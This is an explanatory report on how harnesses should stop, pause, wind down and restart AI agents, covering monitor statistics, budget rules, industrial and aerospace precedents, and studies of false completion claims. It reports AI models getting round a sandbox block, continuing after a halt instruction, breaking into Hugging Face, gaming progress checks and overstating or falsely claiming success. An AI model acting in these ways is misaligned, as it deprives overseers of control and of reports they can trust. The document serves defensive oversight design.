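Reservation can block work that would have fitted within the cap, because it relies on estimates. Another version in the same experiment gave each sub-agent a fixed third of the cap, or 20 units. Each was estimated to need 31 units, so the software refused all three, although two could have run within the shared cap at their actual use of 23 units each.

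### Checks that are sometimes wrong

If a classifier checks every step for suspicious behaviour, even a low false-alarm rate can end most long sound runs. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, and the harness stops at the first flag. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 200 checks is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. If the classifier wrongly flags only 1 step in 4,000, the probability of a false trip over 200 checks is at most 5 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. But the classifier will then also miss more real problems.

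*Think Before You Act* (2026) shows how one team chose such thresholds. Its system, JevAct, reviews actions such as bookings and cancellations before an agent carries them out. A model estimates the probability that the action meets each requirement and counts a requirement as unmet only if that probability is 5 percent or less. The team also discarded questions on which the model confidently reported a violation in more than 10 percent of trial calls. For an airline benchmark, this rule removed 17 of 86 questions. The team disabled another check for that benchmark because it had flagged 26 percent of hand-offs in tasks that the agent otherwise solved.

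This reduced false alarms, but the question filter didn't use information about which calls were wrong, so it could discard a good question about a rule that agents often break. Like RefineAct, JevAct lets an action through once the agent has used up its revisions, so it is not a hard constraint.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a more efficient method, the sequential probability ratio test, which combines the evidence from all the checks so far. Suppose recordings show that the classifier flags 1 percent of steps in sound runs and 30 percent in bad ones. The evidence that the run is bad starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each clean result multiplies it by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The harness stops the run when the evidence reaches an upper boundary.

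Wald's boundary is approximately (1 − β)/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false trip and β is the acceptable probability of missing a bad run. His test also has a lower boundary, at which checking ends and the run counts as sound. A monitor for agents shouldn't use the lower boundary, because a run can go wrong later. Without it, a boundary of 1/α keeps the probability of a false trip at or below α, however many checks there are. For α = 1 percent, the boundary is 100. One flag at the start of a run raises the evidence to 30, and the run continues. A second flag immediately after raises it to 900, and the harness stops the run.

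The guarantee is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and, before every check, bets at fair odds that the run is bad. If the run is sound, each bet leaves the expected value unchanged, since 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 0.707 = 1. Because the gambler never has an advantage and can't go into debt, the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 100 is at most 1 percent. Such tests are called anytime-valid, because the error rate holds even if someone looks after every result and decides whether to go on. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a related method to report rates from a growing log, because an ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if readers can check it whenever they like.

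Wald's test can be slow to stop an agent that goes wrong late in the night. Every clean result lowers the evidence, so after 100 clean checks it would take 12 flags in a row to reach the boundary. One solution is to run 200 tests in parallel, one starting at each check, and stop the agent when their average reaches 100, counting each test that hasn't started as 1. The false-trip guarantee still holds. Three flags in a row are now always enough, because the test that began with the first flag reaches 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000, which alone adds 27,000 / 200 = 135 to the average.

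The table compares the rules for these flag rates, assuming independent errors.

| Stop when | False trips in a sound run of 200 checks | Average checks to stop a run that is bad from the start | Average checks to stop a run that turns bad after 100 clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag appears | 87% | 3 | 3 |
| Two flags appear in a row | 2% | 14 | 14 |
| The evidence reaches 100 | At most 1% | 8 | About 50 |
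| The average of 200 tests reaches 100 | At most 1% | 12–13 | 12–13 |

These figures are valid only if the flag rates are right for the task. A more serious problem is that a classifier that reads the whole history may flag the same harmless phrase at every check, so three flags would represent only one mistake. Showing the classifier only what is new since the last check helps. Any rule that waits for several flags is suitable only for harm that builds up gradually. Preventing a single harmful action, such as deleting the customer table, requires a check before the action is carried out.

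### Fixed caps and no-progress rules

A fixed cap stops a run at the same point whether it is nearly finished or has been stuck for an hour. A no-progress rule ends a run after a set number of consecutive attempts without improvement, called the window. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' version, a run with a cap of m attempts and a window of w ends after at most min(m, w + j) attempts, where j is the last attempt that made progress. With a cap of 10 and a window of 3, a run that last made progress on its second attempt ends after its fifth.

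The measurements matched the formula in all four test cases, and the rule saved between three and seven attempts. The worker in these tests was a simple program that stalled on schedule, so the results confirm the harness's arithmetic but provide little evidence about real agents. At the reported median of 48.3 seconds per turn, seven attempts take nearly six minutes.

The stopping rule depends on how the harness measures progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues use evidence from the independent check, such as the number of records still missing a checksum, and ignore the agent's own account. If any changed file counted as progress, an agent could keep running by changing a line back and forth. A fault in the measurement can also go unnoticed. In an earlier version of their harness, the rule could not fire for one class of agents because the software compared the files with a snapshot that it never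 updated.

Another approach is to look for progress in the text itself. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studied a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. After each round, software converted the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between that list and the previous draft's. The loop ended if the distance stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. Shrivastava compared this rule with several alternatives on the same recorded drafts for 60 questions.

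| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Meaning has stopped changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| The critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Full version, with a model scoring each draft | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

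The rule based on meaning saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed cap of three rounds saved more. Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and had the highest average quality of any practical rule. The full version stopped after fewer rounds but more than doubled token use because it used a model to score every draft. Stopping when the critic approved saved no tokens.

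The main limitations, according to Shrivastava, are that the questions needed only short answers, which left little to gain from revision, and that the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the answers. A longer task might favour the rule based on meaning, but anyone considering such a rule should first check whether a lower cap works as well. A draft that has stopped changing may still be wrong. An agent can also avoid triggering the rule by continually rewording its answer, so Shrivastava's loop keeps a fixed cap that no other setting can switch off.

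A harness can predict whether a run will finish within its budget instead of waiting for it to stall. *TokenCast* (2026) adds the tokens used so far to a forecast of the tokens still needed, and ends the run if the sum exceeds the budget. The researchers replayed 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 on software tasks under seven budgets. With a fixed cap and no forecast, 30 percent of the runs finished under the tightest budget, and the average run used 155,000 tokens. Under the loosest budget, 90 percent finished, and the average was 281,000.

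That comes to about 512,000 tokens per finished run under the tightest budget and 312,000 under the loosest. The tightest budget used more per finished run because the harness cut off many runs after they had already used tokens. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, by contrast, a cap sharply reduced the tokens per solved task. The two studies measure different things, since a finished run may not have solved its task. The results may also differ because the agents do their useful work at different points in a run, which an operator can check in recorded runs before choosing a cap.

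### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

In 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had a $2 million limit on one of its internal accounts, but no automatic control enforced it. On August 1, the company's software built up roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in about 45 minutes, which ultimately cost Knight more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

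The fault began with a stopping rule that no longer worked. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of its code, Power Peg, had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still stopped correctly.

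In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated old code called Power Peg, so on August 1 the eighth server started running Power Peg. It sent millions of orders to the market for 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router.

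The unwanted positions accumulated in the account with the $2 million limit. Senior staff saw them growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It had no connection to the router, so exceeding a limit didn't stop any orders. While looking for the cause in the live system, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there as well.

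An automatic stop would have needed a margin too. Positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so a one-second delay would have put the account more than 2 million dollars over its 2 million dollar limit. Only a check on each order before it left the router, counting the orders already sent, could have kept the account near that limit. The SEC found that Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, and that the firm had no overall capital limit linked to automatic controls. Knight had an automatic shutdown only for some strategies of one trading group, triggered by their profits and losses.

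The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset capital limits. Limits in an agent's harness can also go unenforced, and a limit in a settings file looks like a control even if no code reads it. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own project for limits they had declared but never enforced, and found six.

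## What should happen when the rule fires

A correctly enforced rule can still cause damage if the response is wrong. Suppose the clean-up agent reaches its spending limit while it is moving a customer's records from one table to another. If the harness kills the agent's process, the records may end up in both tables or in neither. If the harness lets the agent finish, the agent overspends. The operator has to choose between these outcomes beforehand, because nobody will be awake when the agent reaches the limit.

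### Five possible responses

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the agent off at once | It is doing harm now, or interfering with the check | Half-finished work stays as it is |
| Stop after a controlled shutdown | A limit has run out, and a short delay does little harm | The shutdown itself needs time and access |
| Pause for a person | Someone could reasonably say yes or no | Nobody answers |
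| Hand over to a simpler controller | Something essential has to keep running | The handover comes too late, or the fallback has the same fault |
| Block one action and go on | Code can identify the bad action, and the other work is harmless | The agent looks for another way to do it |

Some of these responses need a backup. An agent that is refused may try another route, as OpenAI's model did when a sandbox blocked its access to GitHub, so the harness can count refusals and pause the run at the third. A pause also needs a default in case nobody answers. If the clean-up agent asks at 2 a.m. to delete 3,000 rows and the operator is asleep, the harness should treat silence as a refusal. It should also release any lock on the customer table, since the pause may last until morning.

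### Stop categories for machines

The standard classification of stops for industrial machines comes from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the European edition. The right-hand column adds the nearest equivalents for a software agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
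|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately and stops in an uncontrolled way | Kill the process and revoke the credentials |
| 1 | It keeps power until it has stopped, then loses it | Finish or undo the current step, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps power | Leave the agent idle, with its credentials still valid |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 can be used to shut down a machine in a dangerous situation, but category 2 can be used only to change operating modes. The likely reason is that category 2 leaves the machine powered, so it could start moving again. Similarly, a paused agent that still has a working database password could start acting again. A pause is therefore suitable when an agent needs approval, but not when it has started deleting the wrong records.

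A Category 0 stop isn't always the fastest. A heavy saw blade keeps turning for a while after it loses power, whereas a powered motor may be able to brake it. Killing an agent's process can likewise leave its scripts and scheduled jobs running.

All three categories end with the machine at rest. For most machines, this is a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without further harm. Some systems cannot reach a safe state when the rule fires.

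### Ariane 501: a shutdown that worked as specified

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to two identical guidance units, which measured the rocket's position and movement (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). One was active and the other was a running backup. Both had the same software, most of it from the earlier Ariane 4.

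The sequence was as follows:

1. A routine that aligns the guidance unit before lift-off was still running in flight. It calculated a value related to horizontal speed, and this value was much higher than on Ariane 4 because the new rocket followed a different path.
2. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The value didn't fit, and the processor raised an error.
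3. The specification covered any such error. The backup unit reported a failure, saved the details to memory and shut down its processor.
4. Within 72 milliseconds, the active unit did the same, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.
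6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, air pressure tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct system fired.

The alignment routine had no use after lift-off. Ariane 4 needed it to keep running so that the launch team could resume an interrupted countdown quickly, and the developers of Ariane 5 kept it although the new rocket didn't need it. It was due to end about ten seconds after it failed.

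The Board judged that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal" and that the conversion error alone did not doom the flight. A restart was impossible because a unit that has shut down in flight can't easily recalculate which way the rocket is pointing. The Board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. Stopping only the alignment routine would also have been enough.

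The shutdown rule made sense for the random hardware failures its designers had in mind, because a faulty unit should go silent and let the healthy one take over. But a design error affects both units at once, and in this case the rule switched off two units that the Board describes as still healthy. An operator who replaces a failed agent with a second copy of the same model takes a similar risk, because whatever made the first copy fail will probably make the second fail too.

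Another stop on the same flight, the destruction of the rocket, was right. Nobody could save the rocket once the boosters had come away, and destroying it near the launch pad was the least harmful option left. The debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

For systems that can't simply stop, control engineers developed the Simplex architecture. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that takes over when necessary. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call the wider family of such designs run-time assurance. In these designs, a mechanism checks every command and changes the unsafe ones. The main controller can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.

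In the version that looks ahead, each step goes like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in after carrying out that command.
3. From the predicted state, the monitor simulates the fallback controller. It checks that the fallback would stay within the safety limits all the way to a state it can maintain, such as a standstill for a car or a circling path for an aircraft.
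4. If the simulation succeeds, the command goes through. If it fails, the fallback takes control now.

The guarantee requires the system to start in a state from which the fallback works. Every command that passes the check leads to another such state, so the fallback still works whenever a command fails the check. This argument depends on the prediction but not on the quality of the main controller, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model. Some monitors therefore simulate a range of possible futures and switch to the fallback if any of them is unsafe.

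A monitor that acted only when the system reached its limit would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The fallback takes half a second to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

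20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

If the monitor switches 50 metres from the wall, the car stops with almost 7 metres to spare. If it switches at 35 metres, the car has 25 metres left once it starts braking and hits the wall at 10 metres per second. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second has to allow for the 2 metres the car covers between checks, so it should switch at the last check before the distance falls below 45.3 metres. The gap between a spending limit and its trip point is the same kind of margin, but braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 40 metres per second, the car would need 153 metres to stop.

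The same condition applies to the database clean-up. The fallback there is restoring the backup, and the backup rule ensures that the backup works before the agent does anything that needs it. Restoring it also takes time. If the decision takes half an hour, the restore takes three hours, and the company opens at 8 a.m., a wrong deletion after 4:30 a.m. will still affect customers at opening time, so the operator could block deletions from 4:30 onwards.

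A fallback should also differ from the controller it replaces. The lecture slides *Using simplicity to control complexity* give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. For an AI agent that adjusts the cooling in a data center, the fallback might be an ordinary thermostat, provided the harness switches to it before the rooms get too hot for it to control.

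The fallback needs time to run as well. De Niz, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, kept a drone inside a virtual fence by replacing any command that would take it outside. Their checking software had no guaranteed maximum running time and sometimes took too long, so they reserved a small part of each time slot for a second, very simple piece of code that made the drone hover if the check hadn't finished. In their experiments, this code kept the drone inside the fence when the check was late.

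### A fielded case: ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice told the student to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues present Auto GCAS as a form of run-time assurance in which a human is the main controller.

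The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain, and flies the recovery itself when that path comes too close to the ground. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that a warning works only if the pilot is conscious, recognises it and responds correctly. A stop instruction in a prompt similarly depends on the model to recognise when it applies and respond correctly.

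The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. Before that, according to Air Combat Command, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the manufacturer's slightly higher count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Navy is to install the system on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That figure seems to be an estimate from past accidents, and it is harder to confirm than the individual saves.

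*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a flight-test briefing by Skoog, lists the designers' priorities for Auto GCAS in order: do no harm, avoid getting in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The order makes sense for a safety system that pilots can switch off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose its protection.

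To find out what pilots would regard as a false activation, researchers had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the time left before even the most aggressive recovery would scrape the ground, and from these flights set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds left doesn't count as a false activation, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If the same criterion applied to the car in the braking example, the monitor could take over between 73.3 and 43.3 metres from the wall.

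Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned in training. Test pilots who know a system well may trust it more readily than others would.

Two features of the design would be wrong for most agents. Auto GCAS fails open, meaning it does not act if a system it depends on has failed. A recovery based on faulty data could fly the aircraft into the ground, while a conscious pilot can usually avoid the ground unaided. The database clean-up, by contrast, should fail closed. The pilot Auto GCAS monitors can also turn it off. That is reasonable for a trained pilot whose main danger is losing consciousness, but it would make no sense to give an agent the off switch for its own monitor.

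### Winding down a software agent

A controlled shutdown of the clean-up agent could go like this:

1. The harness refuses all new tool calls.
2. It gives the current database operation 30 seconds to finish, then tells the database to undo it.
3. It revokes the agent's credentials and checks that a login with them fails.
4. It cancels any scheduled or delegated work on its list.
5. It records the state of the database and asks the model for a handover note.

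Ordinary code carries out every step except the note. If the model managed its own shutdown, stopping would again depend on the model following instructions, and the OpenAI models in Munirathinam's halt test continued with their task.

**Half-finished transactions.** Most databases can treat several changes as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the harness cuts the connection halfway through, the database undoes the changes. An operator can make a sudden stop much less harmful by requiring the agent to work in small transactions, perhaps 100 rows at a time. But a transaction normally covers only one database. If the agent has removed a customer from the sales database but not yet from the billing system, neither system can undo the other's change. The harness then needs a way to reverse the first change, prepared in advance, such as restoring the customer's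 row from a backup.

If the harness stops a run between a payment request and the payment provider's reply, nobody knows whether the money has gone. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the provider recognises a repeated request and doesn't carry it out again.

The order of the shutdown steps creates a conflict because undoing the agent's work requires access, which the agent could also use to cause more damage. The operator can avoid this by giving the shutdown code its own credentials, so that the harness can revoke the agent's at once and still repair the tables. If the agent might have copied a password or created a new account, cutting off access immediately is safer, even though someone will have to clean up by hand.

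**A reserve for the handover.** An agent that spends its whole budget on tool calls has no money left to explain what it was doing. A possible solution is to adapt De Niz and colleagues' time reserve. In their notation, the full budget is B = C + E, where C is for ordinary work and E is for the enforcer. The harness ends ordinary work when C runs out, leaving E for the handover.

For the clean-up, B is 20 dollars. The handover note may be short, but the model has to process the whole history to write it, so the note costs more at the end of a long run than near the start. If the full history costs 40 cents to process and the note costs 5 cents to write, a reserve of 50 cents is enough. Ordinary work then has to end at 19.50 dollars, less the margin for delay and billing errors. The model should have no tools for this last query, because it might otherwise use the reserve to continue the task.

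The harness should write the factual part of the handover from its own log, including the number of deleted rows, unfinished operations and outstanding payments. The model can add what it was about to try and what it had been unable to explain. If the query to the model fails or exceeds the resources reserved for it, the operator still has the log.

Two rules can also fire together. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One design deals with the more critical danger first, which may mean crossing the boundary. A harness needs a similar ranking. If the spending limit runs out while code is restoring a damaged customer table, the restore should finish, even if it costs a few more dollars.

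### Who has to prove what

Staff often can't tell at first whether a monitor's flag is real, so somebody has to decide what happens while they investigate. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The paper describes the company's 30-minute rule. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the flag is false.

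Under this rule, the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. The system pauses if they are uncertain or if the investigation takes too long. The opposite rule would require staff to prove a violation before stopping anything, and a capable agent's activity can be very hard to reconstruct in half an hour.

A simple calculation shows when this is sensible. Let p be the probability that the flag is real, H the harm from letting a real violation continue, and C the cost of an unnecessary pause. Pausing has the lower expected cost if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means if

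p > C / (C + H).

Suppose an unnecessary pause wastes 20,000 dollars of computer time and a real violation would cost 2 million. Staff should then pause whenever p, the probability that a flag is real, is above about 1 percent. If 2 percent of flags are real, 49 of every 50 pauses will be unnecessary, but the rule will still be worth having. The staff who lose work to those 49 pauses may disagree, a problem that the designers of Auto GCAS took seriously.

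The calculation also explains why the burden of proof differs between systems. Pausing a training run is expensive, but the run can usually continue later from a saved state. Auto GCAS leaves control with the pilot until a collision is almost certain, because taking over wrongly could endanger the flight or end a mission. Shutting down Ariane's guidance units destroyed the rocket. The Inquiry Board nevertheless wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they can demonstrate that it is correct. That assumption is compatible with avoiding a shutdown, because engineers who expect software faults will prepare a response that keeps the rocket flying. The Ariane team had prepared only for broken hardware.

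OpenAI's rule has a few weaknesses. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, and the response can take another 30 minutes, so an agent could have about an hour before it is paused. Teams are only "expected" to pause, so the rule depends on people following it. In the September incident, staff took about two and a half hours to shut down the run. If that alert had the highest priority, the rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

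The rule's effectiveness also depends on what evidence staff accept for clearing a flag. The monitoring examines the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and Fortune cites research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Even so, staff would do better to rely on network logs and file changes than on an innocent-sounding explanation from the model.

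Thirty minutes would be far too long for the clean-up agent, so the harness has to block the deletion and let a person investigate afterwards.

### Who may restart

If the agent can restart itself, a stop is only an interruption. An agent that reaches its limit of 200 calls and restarts with the count at zero effectively has no limit. The agent is also badly placed to judge whether the cause of the stop is gone. If a misunderstanding or a planted instruction led it to delete the wrong records, it will assess the problem based on that same misunderstanding or instruction.

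Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched from unlatched designs. An unlatched fallback returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one keeps control until a separate condition is met, which can be a person's decision. Auto GCAS is latched only briefly, until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. For machines, the US standard NFPA 79 requires a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

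Requiring a person for every restart would be excessive, because many stops have harmless causes. The choice should depend on why the run stopped:

| Why the run stopped | What has to happen first | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| No verified backup existed | The harness verifies one | The harness |
| An outside service timed out | The service responds, and the restart count is below its cap | The harness |
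| The agent asked to pass 1,000 deleted rows | Someone checks the list of rows | The approver |
| Calls or money ran out | Someone reads the log and decides that the task is worth more | The operator, who sets a new limit |
| The agent deleted the wrong rows or tried to get around a check | Staff find the cause, repair the data and replace the credentials | Someone who isn't responsible for finishing the task |
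| The monitor failed | The monitor stops a test run correctly | Whoever maintains the monitor |

An operator with a deadline has an incentive to believe that a problem was a one-off, so someone else should decide when the system can restart after serious damage. OpenAI's restart after the Hugging Face incident was slow for a similar reason. The company reviewed the paused workloads, let some resume under new controls, and required changes to others first. Weeks later, a significant number of the workloads involving its Astra model were still on hold.

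Whoever releases the run also has to decide how much of the agent's history to keep. If the agent continues with its full history, it keeps its progress along with any mistaken assumption or planted instruction that caused the stop. Restarting from the harness's own record is safer after a serious fault, though the agent will have to repeat some work.

Old requests are also dangerous. De Niz and colleagues point out that a late command was calculated from old sensor readings, so the system needs a way to decide whether to use it. A harness should similarly discard any tool call still waiting from before the pause, and recheck approvals and preconditions. After a long pause the backup will also be out of date, so the harness should make and verify a new one before the agent deletes another row.

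## Why a system's own report of completion is weak evidence

Under the operator's last rule, the clean-up is done when a restore test and a record count both pass. Many harnesses, including DeepSeek's, have no such rule and treat a run as finished when the agent reports that it is. Researchers have measured two errors that agents make in judging this: stopping before the work is done, and carrying on afterwards because they haven't recognised that the goal is met.

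### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two errors with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 short household tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent sees only the view from where it stands and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end each task with a report, such as "success" or "off", and software compares that report with the true state of the simulation. Each model therefore gets one score for reaching the goal and another for both reaching it and reporting it correctly.

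The researchers tested 20 models and analysed ten of them closely. These five show the range:

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached the goal and reported it correctly | Made a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | Under 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

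Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but their scores for both reaching and reporting it differ by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of those it used up its remaining steps without reporting success, mostly by moving around the house. Claude Sonnet 4 made the opposite error, with more than three false reports for every correct one. Across the ten models, 65 to 88 percent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models misjudged the situation or used the report to end the task.

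In a second experiment, the software told agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 points more often, and its score for both reaching the goal and correctly reporting it rose by nearly as much. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its score for reaching the goal and reporting it rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ran out of steps more often.

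An agent at a command line has better evidence than a household agent, because it can run a program and read the result. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and asked them to get the code working. The 51 tasks came from artificial intelligence, computer systems and other sciences. A hidden test then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper, such as a few steps of training. The researchers' own installations passed all 51 tests, so every task was possible.

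Five models attempted each task in the same harness, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. In 102 of the failures, the agent itself had ended the run. Each agent had to write a summary of the installation's status, and in 60 of those 102 runs the agent claimed success.

| Model | Runs the agent ended itself | Of these, passed the hidden test | Of these, failed but claimed success | Runs cut off at a limit that passed anyway |
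|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 | 4 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 | 1 of 23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 32 | 4 | 11 | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 17 | 1 of 6 |
| All five | 161 | 59 | 60 | 15 of 94 |

In the runs that agents ended themselves, at most 58 of 118 claims of success were true, because one of the 59 installations that passed had the status "partial". The last column shows the opposite, milder error. In 15 runs, the software already worked when the agent ran out of time or steps, perhaps while still checking or tidying up. A harness that accepted only self-declared successes would have discarded those 15, about a fifth of the working installations.

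The agents' instructions probably explain some of the false claims. Wang and colleagues told them to run "a simple smoke test", a quick check that the software starts, and not to run the paper's full experiments. An agent that followed these instructions could easily miss a fault that the hidden test would find.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports in which a coding agent described what it had done, sampled from real developers' sessions in SWE-chat. It compares each report with the commands and results that preceded it. In 162 of the reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it. Of these, 57 contained three or more such claims.

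A single wrong number in an otherwise accurate report is enough to count, so the figure doesn't mean that 37 percent of the tasks were unfinished. But most of the problems that users notice seem to involve overstated success. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that the agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and in 69 percent of these the agent had overstated what the work achieved. Sorting out such a problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, although one case in ten took more than half an hour.

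### The progress mirage

An agent with an open-ended goal can report progress for a long time without making any. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) calls this a progress mirage. The experiment is a small pilot, but it isolates the effect of who judges the work.

The researchers had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to get more people to register. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties: whether there was a clear sign-up button, page size, the number of registration steps and text length. The agent didn't know this formula, and the researchers confirmed before every run that it had no network connection to the simulator.

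Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, an evaluator accepted or rejected it, and the harness undid it if the evaluator had rejected it. The agent, its tools and the task were always the same, but there were three different evaluators:

- **The agent's own word.** The harness accepted any change if the agent had edited the files and given a reason.
- **A stronger model.** This judge read the complete files, the proposed change and its own earlier verdicts, but had no access to the number of sign-ups. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page slower.
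- **The measured result.** The harness accepted a change only if the simulator showed more sign-ups.

Park and Choi ran each version three times, for 54 cycles in all. Sign-ups started at an average of 33.3. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 30 of them (56 percent). The table converts the published rates into counts.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Rejected real improvements | Highest sign-ups (average) | Final sign-ups (average) |
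|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own word | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured result | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

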